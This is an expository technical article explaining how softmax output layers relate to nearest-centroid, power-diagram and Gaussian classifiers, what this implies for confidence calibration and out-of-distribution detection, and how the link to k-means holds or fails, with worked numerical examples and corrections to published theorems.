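# Softmax output layers as nearest-centroid classifiers, and what distance says about confidence on unfamiliar inputs

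## What do a softmax layer and a nearest-centroid rule each compute?

A softmax layer is the last stage of most neural networks that sort inputs into classes. It converts one raw score per class into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the largest probability is the network's answer. A nearest-centroid classifier represents each class by a point, its centroid, and assigns an input to the class with the closest centroid. Both methods divide the classes into flat-sided regions, and under certain conditions they classify every input identically. They differ in confidence, which matters because engineers often use the largest softmax probability to decide whether to trust an answer or hand the case to a person.

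### From an input to a probability

It helps to cut a neural classifier in two, as Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, do. Everything up to the layer before the last is a feature extractor. It turns an input, say the pixels of a photograph, into a list of d numbers, the feature vector z, which one can picture as a point in a space of d dimensions. What remains is a single linear layer. For each class k, from 1 to K, this layer has a weight vector w_k with d entries and one further number b_k, the bias. The score of class k is

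s_k = w_k·z + b_k

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. This raw score is the logit of class k. All the complicated, curved processing happens in the extractor, and the last layer only takes weighted sums.

Logits can be negative, and nothing makes them add up to 1. The softmax function fixes both problems by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

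p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* works through an example with three classes and logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The table shows the calculation for these logits, then repeats it with 5 added to each.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logit plus 5 | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
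| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | 7.2 | 1339.4 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 5.3 | 200.3 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 13.09 | 1 | | 1943.2 | 1 |

The answer is "chicken", and the softmax confidence, the largest of the probabilities, is 0.69. Exponentiation preserves order, so the class with the largest logit is always the most probable, and finding it doesn't require computing the softmax.

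The right half of the table shows that adding the same number a to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The addition multiplies every exponential by exp(a), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The number a can depend on z, and so differ from one input to the next, as long as it is the same for all K classes. Logits of −99.0, −97.8 and −99.7 would therefore give the same three probabilities again. Chicken's logit is still 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is still exp(1.2), or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. Because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits, they don't show whether all the logits were high or all of them were low.

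Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling all three keeps chicken the most probable class but raises its probability from 0.69 to 0.90. Engineers often divide all the logits by a positive number T, called the temperature, to make the probabilities less extreme (T above 1) or more extreme (T below 1).

Training usually works by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log of the probability the network gives to the true class. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3. The loss never quite reaches zero, so even after a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights and biases of the last layer by a common factor still lowers it. This scaling moves every probability closer to 0 or 1 without changing any prediction.

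### From an input to the nearest point

The nearest-centroid rule gives each class k a centroid c_k, a point in the same space as z, and picks the class with the smallest squared distance ‖z − c_k‖². A natural choice of centroid is the class mean μ_k, the average feature vector of the training examples of class k, but the rule works with any K points.

For example, three centroids might lie on a plane at A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). A feature vector at (3, 1) has squared distances of 10, 2 and 18 to them, so the nearest-centroid rule assigns it to B. Assigning every point this way divides the plane into three regions. The border between A and B lies on the vertical line x = 2, the border between A and C on the horizontal line y = 2, and the border between B and C on the diagonal y = x. All three borders meet at (2, 2). This division is called a Voronoi diagram, and each region is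 a cell.

The cells in this drawing have no outer edge. A point at (40, 1) is about 36 units from B, nine times the distance between A and B, but it still belongs to B because A and C are further away. The rule only compares distances, so it puts no limit on how far a point can be from its nearest centroid.

Softmax regions also have flat borders. Class j scores higher than class k wherever (w_j − w_k)·z + (b_j − b_k) is positive, and the points where this expression equals zero form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on. Hess and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the last layer, its weights determine a set of centroids whose cells are exactly the softmax regions.

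The paper's title also mentions k-means, a method for finding groups in unlabeled data. It starts with K centroids and alternates between two steps. In the assignment step, each data point joins its nearest centroid. In the update step, each centroid moves to the mean of its points. Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the two centroids start at 1 and 2. The first assignment step leaves 1 on its own and groups 2, 9 and 10 together, so the update step moves the second centroid to 7. In the next round, 2 joins the first group, the centroids move to 1.5 and 9.5, and after that nothing changes. Neither step can increase the total squared distance from points to their centroids, so the procedure eventually stops, though not always at the best grouping. A nearest-centroid classifier performs only the assignment step, using centroids obtained another way.

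### What people ask of a confidence score

The weakest requirement on a classifier's scores is that the largest one belongs to the right class. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds, so it depends only on which class scores highest.

A stronger request is that the number should mean what it appears to mean. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it in terms of frequency: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A classifier has perfect calibration if, for every p between 0 and 1, its predictions with confidence p are right with probability p. No finite test set can check every value of p, so researchers sort the predictions into M bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

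ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m of the n predictions fall into bin m, acc_m is the share of those that are correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Say 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them are right, while the other 40 average 0.60 and 22 of them are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were badly overconfident, but Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that newer networks are often better calibrated without any correction. They also warn that expected calibration error (ECE) is sensitive to the choice of bins. ECE also has a more basic limit, because a classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns every input a confidence of 0.70 has an ECE of about zero, even though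 its confidence is useless for telling one input from another.

Calibration also depends on the data used to measure it. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). An X-ray is OOD for a classifier of cats, chickens and dogs, and none of its three answers can be right, so the user wants a warning. For OOD detection, the score should be higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones, so that a threshold can separate them.

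The usual measure of how well this works is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, interpret it more intuitively as the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the in-distribution scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the OOD scores are 0.7 and 0.5, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

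A user has to pick one threshold, however, and FPR95 measures performance at a specific one. *EulerLoRA* (2026) sets the threshold to keep at least 95% of in-distribution inputs and defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that also pass. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives an FPR95 near 0.95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports that baseline but swaps the roles, so its threshold catches 95% of anomalies and its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake. The two versions aren't comparable. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the roles and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

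A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a worrying FPR95. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) trained an ordinary network on SVHN, a collection of images of house numbers, and used its softmax confidence to pick out images from other collections. The AUROC was 0.948, but the FPR95 was 0.34, so about a third of the foreign images would have passed as SVHN images.

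### Doing one job well and another badly

A softmax classifier's confidence can be badly wrong as a probability of being right and still help separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a small classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, even though noise has no correct digit. Confidence still separated real digits from noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence.

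Better probabilities on familiar data don't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar data. Label smoothing is a training method that discourages extreme probabilities by setting the target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreading the remainder over the other classes. In the SVHN experiments of Kalampalikis and colleagues, it left accuracy almost unchanged (95.8% before, 96.0% after) and cut the average cross-entropy on test images from 0.32 to 0.23. Cross-entropy doesn't measure calibration alone, but with accuracy nearly fixed, a drop of that size means better probabilities on familiar images. However, the AUROC for OOD detection fell from 0.948 to 0.806. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, label smoothing improved both cross-entropy and AUROC. On SVHN, the paper's own method, which trains the last layer more slowly than the rest of the network, also improved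 both.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that a training penalty aimed at calibration improved calibration but not out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. It attributes this to the penalty acting only on in-distribution performance.

Temperature is a cleaner test, because dividing all logits by the same T can never change the predicted class. Temperature scaling chooses T on held-out data to make the probabilities fit better. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), it lowered the ECE of three networks on CIFAR-100 but had little effect on how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. With more than two classes, however, temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. One image has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another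 has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others. At a temperature of 0.3, the first image's confidence rises to 0.59 and the second's to 0.77. Softmax confidence depends on all the gaps between logits, and the first image's confidence rises less because its leading class has a close rival, while the second's is well ahead of all three others.

A softmax layer in effect assigns an input to the class whose centroid is nearest in feature space. The confidence it gives that class does not reflect how near the centroid is, although distance would seem an obvious basis for a confidence score.

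## When is a softmax classifier exactly a nearest-centroid classifier?

Every nearest-centroid classifier is a linear classifier, so a softmax layer can always reproduce one. But a given softmax layer has the same decision regions as a nearest-centroid classifier only if its weights and biases meet certain conditions, and some published statements of those conditions contain mistakes. Expanding one squared distance is enough to check most of these statements.

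### Logits as adjusted distances

The squared distance from a feature vector z to the weight vector of class k is

‖z − w_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 w_k·z + ‖w_k‖²

Solving for w_k·z and adding the bias gives

w_k·z + b_k = ½‖z‖² − ½ [‖z − w_k‖² − (‖w_k‖² + 2b_k)]

The term ½‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which logit is largest. The class with the largest logit is therefore the class with the smallest value of ‖z − w_k‖² − r_k, where r_k = ‖w_k‖² + 2b_k. This holds for any weights, biases and number of classes.

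This rule divides space into what geometers call a power diagram, a Voronoi diagram in which a number for each centroid, here r_k, is subtracted from the squared distance to it before the distances are compared. In *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) prove that for any set of linear functions, the regions where each one is largest form a power diagram, with the same centroids and r_k as here. They also extend the result to the hidden layers of many common networks. Some of the r_k can be negative, because only the differences between them matter and adding the same number to all of them changes no comparison.

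A nearest-centroid classifier can be written as a linear layer with w_k = c_k and b_k = −½‖c_k‖², which makes every r_k zero. For the earlier centroids A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4), the biases are 0, −8 and −8. At (3, 1) the logits are 0, 4 and −4, and the squared distances are 10, 2 and 18, so B has both the largest logit and the smallest distance.

In a Voronoi diagram, the border between two classes crosses the line joining their centroids halfway. In a power diagram the border is still at right angles to that line, but it crosses at a distance of

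D/2 + (r_j − r_k) / (2D)

from w_j in the direction of w_k, where D is the distance between the two. The class with the larger r gets more of the space. If the two numbers differ by more than D², the border lies beyond one of the centroids altogether, and that centroid is in the other class's cell. This takes nothing exotic. With a single feature, weights of 1 and 3 and no biases, the second class wins for every positive z, including z = 1, the first class's own centroid. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, who use power diagrams to study what networks have learned, also warn that a centroid may lie outside its own region.

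Biases can therefore resize the cells without moving the centroids. Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, use this in a language model that produces several tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. They draw 512 random vectors of length 1 and assign each to the token with the highest score, which is a dot product plus an adjustable offset. They then repeatedly raise the offsets of tokens with too few vectors and lower the offsets of tokens with too many, until each token's share of the 512 roughly matches its probability. Their appendix derives the same identity, with the offset in place of the bias.

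Because all the borders are flat, each cell is convex, which means that if two feature vectors belong to a class, so does every point on the straight line between them. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) prove this for the last layer and measure how nearly it holds in earlier layers, where it isn't guaranteed. It isn't guaranteed for the original inputs either, so blending two photographs of chickens pixel by pixel may produce an image that the network doesn't classify as a chicken.

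### When the weight vectors are the centroids

If r_k is the same for all classes, it drops out of the comparison, and the power diagram is a plain Voronoi diagram around the weight vectors. In a layer without biases, r_k is the same for all classes only when all the weight vectors have the same length.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes the regions in which a language model picks each token as Voronoi cells around the token vectors. The derivation correctly assumes that the vectors have equal length, but the formal definition omits this assumption and requires only zero biases and output vectors identical to the input vectors. Without equal lengths, the definition gives the wrong regions.

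A small example, used throughout this section, makes the error visible. Take three classes in a plane, with zero biases and weight vectors

w_1 = (2, 0), w_2 = (0, 1), w_3 = (−1, −1)

At z = (1, 1) the logits are 2, 1 and −2, so the classifier picks class 1. The squared distances from z to the weight vectors are 2, 1 and 8, so the nearest weight vector belongs to class 2. Subtracting r_k, which is 4, 1 and 2 for the three classes, gives −2, 0 and 6, and class 1 now has the smallest value.

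Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Learning as Cluster-Induced Voronoi Diagrams*, give a condition that looks different. Their subject is classification from a handful of examples per class, and their theorem says that a linear classifier is a Voronoi diagram with centroids ½w_k if b_k = −¼‖w_k‖². The factor of ¼ comes from halving the centroids. Expanding the squared distance to ½w_k gives

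w_k·z + b_k = ‖z‖² − ‖z − ½w_k‖² + (b_k + ¼‖w_k‖²)

and their condition sets the last bracket to zero. Having the same value for every class would do just as well. For centroids at w_k, by contrast, the biases have to equal −½‖w_k‖² plus a common constant. The two conditions don't conflict. They pick out different classifiers, each of which has its centroids at a convenient place.

Ordinary training enforces neither condition. Ma and colleagues impose theirs while fitting the classifier, which removes the freedom to choose the biases. For an already trained layer, the useful question is whether some other points could serve as centroids.

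### Shifting the weight vectors onto a sphere

In their Theorem 1, Hess and colleagues consider a softmax layer without biases that takes d-dimensional features and has K classes. They claim that if d is at least K − 1, there are K centroids, all equally far from the origin, such that the layer always picks the class of the nearest one.

To prove this, we add the same vector v to every weight vector w_k. This changes every logit by the same amount, v·z, so the predicted class and the softmax probabilities stay the same. We choose v so that the shifted vectors c_k = w_k + v all have the same length. With equal lengths and no biases, the identity above implies that the largest c_k·z belongs to the c_k nearest to z. Since the shift doesn't change the prediction, the original layer picks that class too.

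This argument doesn't depend on the feature extractor. Hess and colleagues add that its activation functions should be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast their outputs can change, but the proof doesn't use this condition.

The resulting cells are cones with their tips at the origin. Without biases, multiplying z by any positive number multiplies every logit by that number and doesn't change the predicted class, so a cell that contains a point also contains the ray from the origin through that point. In two dimensions the cells are wedges that extend outward without limit.

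It remains to find v. Setting the squared length of w_1 + v equal to that of w_l + v, and cancelling ‖v‖², leaves one linear equation for each of the other classes:

2(w_1 − w_l)·v = ‖w_l‖² − ‖w_1‖², for l = 2, …, K

The paper prints the right-hand side with the opposite sign. The theorem doesn't depend on this algebra error, but code that uses the printed version will compute the wrong centroids.

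For the three-class example, the equations are

4v₁ − 2v₂ = −3 and 6v₁ + 2v₂ = −2

where v₁ and v₂ are the two coordinates of v. Adding them gives v₁ = −0.5, and then v₂ = 0.5. The centroids are

c_1 = (1.5, 0.5), c_2 = (−0.5, 1.5), c_3 = (−1.5, −0.5)

and each has a squared length of 2.5. With the printed sign, v would be (0.5, −0.5) and the squared lengths would be 6.5, 0.5 and 2.5.

The table checks the result at z = (1, 3), where the layer picks class 2, and at the troublesome point (1, 1).

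| Feature vector | Class | Logit | Squared distance to w_k | The same minus r_k | Squared distance to c_k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 6.5 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | −4 | 20 | 18 | 18.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | −2 | 8 | 6 | 8.5 |

The last two columns agree with the logits at both points. The margins also agree, with each difference in squared distance being twice the difference in logits. At (1, 3), class 2's logit is 1 higher than class 1's, and its squared distance is 2 smaller. Its logit is 7 higher than class 3's, and its squared distance is 14 smaller.

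### Why enough dimensions are not enough

The second mistake in the theorem is more serious than the sign error. Hess and colleagues infer that v exists from the condition d ≥ K − 1, which means that there are at least as many unknowns as equations. But a system of equations can be inconsistent however many unknowns it has.

Take three classes in the plane again, with no biases and with weight vectors (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Here d = 2 and K = 3, so the condition holds. After a shift by v, the first and third vectors have equal lengths only if v₁ = 0. Their squared lengths are then 1 + v₂², but the middle vector's is v₂², so no v makes all three lengths equal.

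No three distinct centroids in the plane can reproduce this classifier. If x is the first coordinate of z, the logits are −x, 0 and x. The middle logit is never larger than both of the others, so no point is assigned to the middle class except in a tie. In a Voronoi diagram with distinct centroids, every class has a small area around its centroid that is assigned to it without ties. The same mismatch occurs for any three distinct weight vectors on a line if the biases are zero, because the middle logit is then a weighted average of the outer two.

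The theorem holds if the weight vectors are affinely independent, meaning that the K − 1 differences w_l − w_1 are linearly independent. The equations for v then always have a solution. Three points are affinely independent if they form a triangle, and four if they form a non-flat tetrahedron. Affine independence requires d ≥ K − 1, which may be why the theorem uses the weaker condition. Two different weight vectors are always affinely independent, so the theorem is correct as printed for two classes.

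Affine independence is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary. The shifted vectors w_k + v all have the same length exactly when the point −v is equally far from every w_k, so a suitable v exists exactly when the weight vectors lie on a common sphere (a circle in two dimensions). For example, the corners of a square are affinely dependent but lie on a circle, so a layer with those four weight vectors is a nearest-centroid classifier.

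When the features greatly outnumber the classes, as with 512 features and 10 classes, exact affine dependence would be a coincidence, and a tiny random change to the weights would almost certainly remove it. The theorem then guarantees that centroids exist, but they may be far from the features if the weight vectors are still nearly dependent. For example, if the middle weight vector of the counterexample is moved from (0, 0) to (0, 0.01), the three points form a very flat triangle and the theorem applies. But the circle through them is very large, and v is about (0, 50). The centroids are roughly (−1, 50), (0, 50) and (1, 50), about 50 units from the origin, although no weight vector is longer than 1.

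A related problem, raised by Hess and colleagues, is that many networks end their feature extractor with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while the theorem's centroids can have negative coordinates. With a ReLU, no feature vector in the three-class example could equal c_3 = (−1.5, −0.5). The closest possible one would be the origin, about 1.6 units away.

Classes that can never win turn up in real models, though rarely. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for them in 7 language models and 143 translation models. Without biases, a token can never win if its weight vector lies inside the shape spanned by the others, as the middle vector does above. With biases, the test is more involved. For each token, their program starts with the token's own weight vector as the feature vector.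 If another token wins there, the program reflects the feature vector across the border between the two tokens and tests again. Tokens that still haven't won after a set number of steps go to a slower, exact test, which checks whether any feature vector satisfies all the required inequalities at once. Tokens that could never win appeared in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models, and they were mostly rare or garbled. Every token can win in the other 137 models, but their regions may still not form a Voronoi diagram, since a power diagram can give every class a cell without being a Voronoi diagram.

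### More classes than the dimensions allow

A language model's weight vectors cannot be affinely independent, because there are too many of them for the number of features. Godey and Artzi (*Lost in Backpropagation*, 2026) note that the number of features is commonly orders of magnitude smaller than the vocabulary. The largest output layer in their experiments has 4,096 features for 49,152 tokens. Finding v would mean solving 49,151 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is possible only if the weight vectors happen to lie on a common sphere.

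The weight vectors could lie on a sphere. Godey and Artzi prove that, with suitable weights, two features are enough for any token to get the highest score, however large the vocabulary. One way to do this is to spread the weight vectors around a circle, because each class then scores highest at its own weight vector. But training may not find such an arrangement. When Godey and Artzi trained a small model with 576 features on sequences that just repeat one symbol, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew. For the largest vocabularies, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly.

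One additional coordinate always restores a nearest-centroid reading, whatever the weights. Choose a number M at least as large as the largest r_k, and define

lifted centroid of class k = (w_k, √(M − r_k)), lifted feature vector = (z, 0)

The squared distance between the two is

‖z − w_k‖² + M − r_k = ‖z‖² + M − 2(w_k·z + b_k)

Since ‖z‖² and M are the same for all classes, the nearest lifted centroid belongs to the class with the largest logit. The extra coordinate accounts for both unequal lengths and biases. Each lifted centroid sits directly above its weight vector in the feature space, and a smaller r_k puts it higher. The power diagram is the slice of the lifted centroids' ordinary Voronoi diagram that lies in the feature space. Balestriero and colleagues illustrate power diagrams with the same construction, but their caption gives the height as r_k, which doesn't fit their definition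 because a class with a larger r_k has to sit lower.

The trick comes from search engines, which often need to find the stored vector with the largest dot product with a query. It lets them use fast methods for finding the nearest vector. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) credits the version without biases to Bachrach and colleagues (2014). In that version the height is √(M − ‖w_k‖²), so all the lifted vectors lie on a sphere of radius √M around the origin. *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings* (2026) uses the same formula.

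Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating with Graph Representations for Fast and Scalable Decoding*, applied the idea to the softmax layer of a language model. They add two coordinates to each token's weight vector, one for the bias and one to make all the vectors the same length, and extend the feature vector z to (z, 1, 0). The most probable tokens are then exactly the nearest neighbors of the extended feature vector, so a program can search for them without computing every logit. In a German-to-English translation system with a vocabulary of 50,000, this made the softmax step more than 14 times faster with almost no loss of quality. The conversion to distances is exact, and the small errors come from the search, which sometimes misses a near neighbor.

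The lifted version is less appealing as a picture of what the classifier has learned. Feature vectors stay on the floor, so an input is always at least √(M − r_k) from the centroid of class k, and M is arbitrary. With M = 1, the counterexample's lifted centroids are (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The middle class now has a proper cell, as every class in a Voronoi diagram must, but the cell touches the floor only along the line where all three classes tie.

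### One classifier, many sets of centroids

Hess and colleagues obtain their centroids by shifting the weight vectors. Stretching them works too, and this leads to a more general condition that also covers biases. Let s be any positive number (a scale factor, unrelated to the logits s_k) and try the centroids c_k = s·w_k + v. Expanding the squared distance shows that they reproduce the layer whenever

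‖s·w_k + v‖² + 2s·b_k is the same for every class

With s = 1 and v = 0, this is the condition for centroids at the weight vectors. With s = ½ and v = 0, it gives Ma and colleagues' factor of ¼. With s = 1 and no biases, it is the condition in Theorem 1. Comparing class 1 with each of the other classes turns it into linear equations for v:

2(w_1 − w_l)·v = s(‖w_l‖² − ‖w_1‖²) + 2(b_l − b_1)

If the weight vectors are affinely independent, these equations have a solution for every s and any biases, so Theorem 1 holds without its assumption that the biases are zero. Hess and colleagues suggest treating a bias as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1, which would put the centroids in d + 1 dimensions. Under affine independence the extra dimension is unnecessary, although with biases the centroids are generally no longer equally far from the origin.

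A layer with affinely independent weight vectors thus has infinitely many sets of centroids. So does a layer without biases whose weight vectors lie on a common sphere, because v can grow in proportion to s. Other layers can have only one set. For example, if the weight vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the biases are −½‖w_k‖², the centroids must be the weight vectors themselves. In the three-class example, s = 4 gives v = (−2, 2) and the centroids (6, 2), (−2, 6) and (−6, −2), which are four times as far from the origin as before. The squared distances from z = (1, 3) are then 26, 18 and 74. Class 2's centroid is still the nearest, but its distance has doubled from about 2.1 to about 4.2.

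The choice of s can even reverse which of two inputs is closer to its centroid. The inputs (1.5, 0.5) and (6, 2) both belong to class 1. With s = 1, the first is exactly at the centroid and the second is about 4.7 units away. With s = 4, the second is at the centroid and the first is about 4.7 units away. If distance to the centroid measured how typical an input is of its class, changing s from 1 to 4 would swap which input is typical and which is an outlier.

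The softmax probabilities can't settle the matter, because both descriptions reproduce them exactly. For centroids of this form,

p_k = exp(−‖z − c_k‖² / (2s)) / Σ_j exp(−‖z − c_j‖² / (2s))

and the larger scale makes up for the larger distances. When d is greater than K − 1, there is still more freedom. One can move all the centroids together in any direction at right angles to the differences between the weight vectors. This adds the same amount to every squared distance and changes no probability, so with s = 1 alone the centroids can be as far from the data as one likes.

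In general, then, a softmax classifier doesn't determine a distance to the centroid on its own. Specifying that distance requires additional information, most naturally the positions of the training data. Whether the centroids can then be the class means depends on how the network was trained.

### Softmax as the answer to a question about Gaussians

The scale s has a natural meaning if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to d dimensions. Suppose class k makes up a share q_k of all inputs, and its feature vectors scatter around a center c_k with the same variance σ² in every direction. Suppose also that σ² is the same for all classes. Statisticians call this a shared spherical covariance. The density of class k at the point z is

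p(z | k) = A · exp(−‖z − c_k‖² / (2σ²))

where A depends only on σ² and d. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input with feature vector z belongs to class k is

p(k | z) = q_k · p(z | k) / Σ_j q_j · p(z | j)

Expand the squared distance in each exponential. The factors A and exp(−‖z‖² / (2σ²)) appear in every term of the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. What is left in the numerator is

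exp(c_k·z / σ² − ‖c_k‖² / (2σ²) + log q_k)

This is exactly a softmax with

w_k = c_k / σ² and b_k = log q_k − ‖c_k‖² / (2σ²)

If the layer has these weights and biases, its softmax probabilities are the true ones for data of this kind. In *A Discriminative Gaussian Mixture Model with Sparsity*, Hayashi and Uchida explain the softmax layer as a model with one Gaussian per class. They then replace it with one that allows several Gaussians per class and borders that aren't flat.

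If all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the nearest center. Otherwise it is the class with the smallest value of ‖z − c_k‖² − 2σ² log q_k, and the resulting regions again form a power diagram. For example, with one feature, σ = 1, and two classes centered at 0 and 4, the border moves from 2 to about 2.55 if 90% of inputs belong to the first class. A feature value of 2.3 is then closer to the second center but more likely to belong to the first class, because that class is much more common. A strict nearest-centroid rule would therefore make more mistakes than one that accounts for class frequencies.

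The shared covariance does real work in this derivation. If one class were more spread out than another, the terms in ‖z‖² would no longer cancel and the borders between the classes would be curved, which a linear layer can't reproduce. The covariance doesn't have to be spherical, though. If all classes share a covariance matrix Σ with more spread in some directions than in others, the result is still a softmax, with

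w_k = Σ⁻¹c_k and b_k = log q_k − ½ c_k·Σ⁻¹c_k

If the classes are equally common, the most probable class is then the one whose center is nearest in Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of the spread along it. The regions assigned to the classes may also form a Voronoi diagram in ordinary distance, but around points other than the class centers.

It would be a mistake to run the argument backwards and conclude that a well-fitting softmax layer has Gaussian features. The three-class layer gives exact probabilities for equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1 around (1.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). It also gives exact probabilities for classes with variance 4 around the centers that are four times as far out. In fact it fits any equally common classes whose densities have the form

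p(z | k) = h(z) · exp(w_k·z + a_k)

where h is a non-negative function shared by all the classes and each a_k is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1, as long as the a_k come out equal. In the Gaussian case, h is the factor that falls off with distance from the origin. Bayes' rule cancels h whatever its shape, so the softmax probabilities are the same whether feature vectors near z are common or almost never occur.

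## Is this k-means, and do trained networks put their centroids at the class means?

Hess and colleagues named their paper *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, and their proof supports about half of that title. k-means looks for the groups Y and the centroids C that minimize

‖F − YC‖²

where each row of F is the feature vector of one example, each row of C is a centroid, and each row of Y has a single 1 marking the example's group. The expression is the total squared distance from the points to the centroids of their groups. Hess and colleagues show that a network's predictions minimize it over Y, with C computed from the weights of the last layer. That is the assignment step. Their theorem has no update step, so it gives no reason to expect any centroid to lie at the mean of its points.

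Their paper does include an update step later, in a procedure for retraining a finished network. The procedure places each centroid at its class mean and then adjusts the feature extractor so that the training examples land closer to their centroids. This isn't k-means either, because the labels fix the groups in advance and the data points move, which they never do in k-means.

### Three borders for four points

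A small example with one feature shows how much the methods can differ. Class A has training examples at −9 and −1, and class B has two at 1.

| Method | Centroids | Border | Class given to the example at −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax layer after long training | any pair symmetric about 0 | 0 | A |
| Nearest class mean | −5 and 1 | −2 | B |
| k-means, started at the class means | −9 and 0.33 | −4.33 | B |

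The first row follows from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues (2018), restated in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). If the features are fixed and flat borders can separate the classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy almost always tends towards the classifier with the widest margin. The border then depends only on the examples closest to it, here those at −1 and 1. Moving the example at −9 to −900 would shift the class mean and the k-means centroid but not the border.

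Zhang and Boykov (2023), in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM*, found the same difference in training without labels. Entropy clustering fits a softmax layer to unlabeled data by rewarding confident predictions on each input and equal use of the classes overall. An earlier proof had equated one version of it with soft k-means, in which each point can belong partly to several centroids. Zhang and Boykov traced the error to the denominator of the softmax, which the proof had left out. The full expression for one input is

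−log p_k = −w_k·z + log Σ_j exp(w_j·z)

Without the last term, this is linear in z. Adding the usual penalty on the squared length of the weights and a ‖z‖² term that doesn't depend on the weights gives ½‖z − w_k‖², which looks like the k-means objective. With the last term included, the total is no longer a squared distance.

Their counterexamples use elongated clusters. k-means splits these clusters because it favors compact groups, while entropy clustering puts the border in the widest gap. If k-means starts from the entropy solution, it moves to its own solution, and gradient descent on the entropy loss then moves back. The two methods agree when the clusters are round Gaussian clouds of equal spread.

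### The limit that does give k-means

There is a correct version of the link, but it needs a different training objective. Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez (2026), in *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments*, study a layer that shares each point z among K centroids. The share of centroid k is proportional to exp(−‖z − c_k‖² / (2σ²)), as in the distance form of softmax from the previous section, with σ² as the scale s. The "RBF" in the title stands for radial basis function, a function of the distance to a center. The layer's training cost for one point is

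F(z) = −2σ² log Σ_j exp(−‖z − c_j‖² / (2σ²))

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large. F(z) therefore lies between the squared distance to the nearest centroid and 2σ² log K below it. With 10 centroids and σ = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.046 per point. As σ goes to zero, the gap vanishes and the best centroids for the soft objective approach best centroids for k-means.

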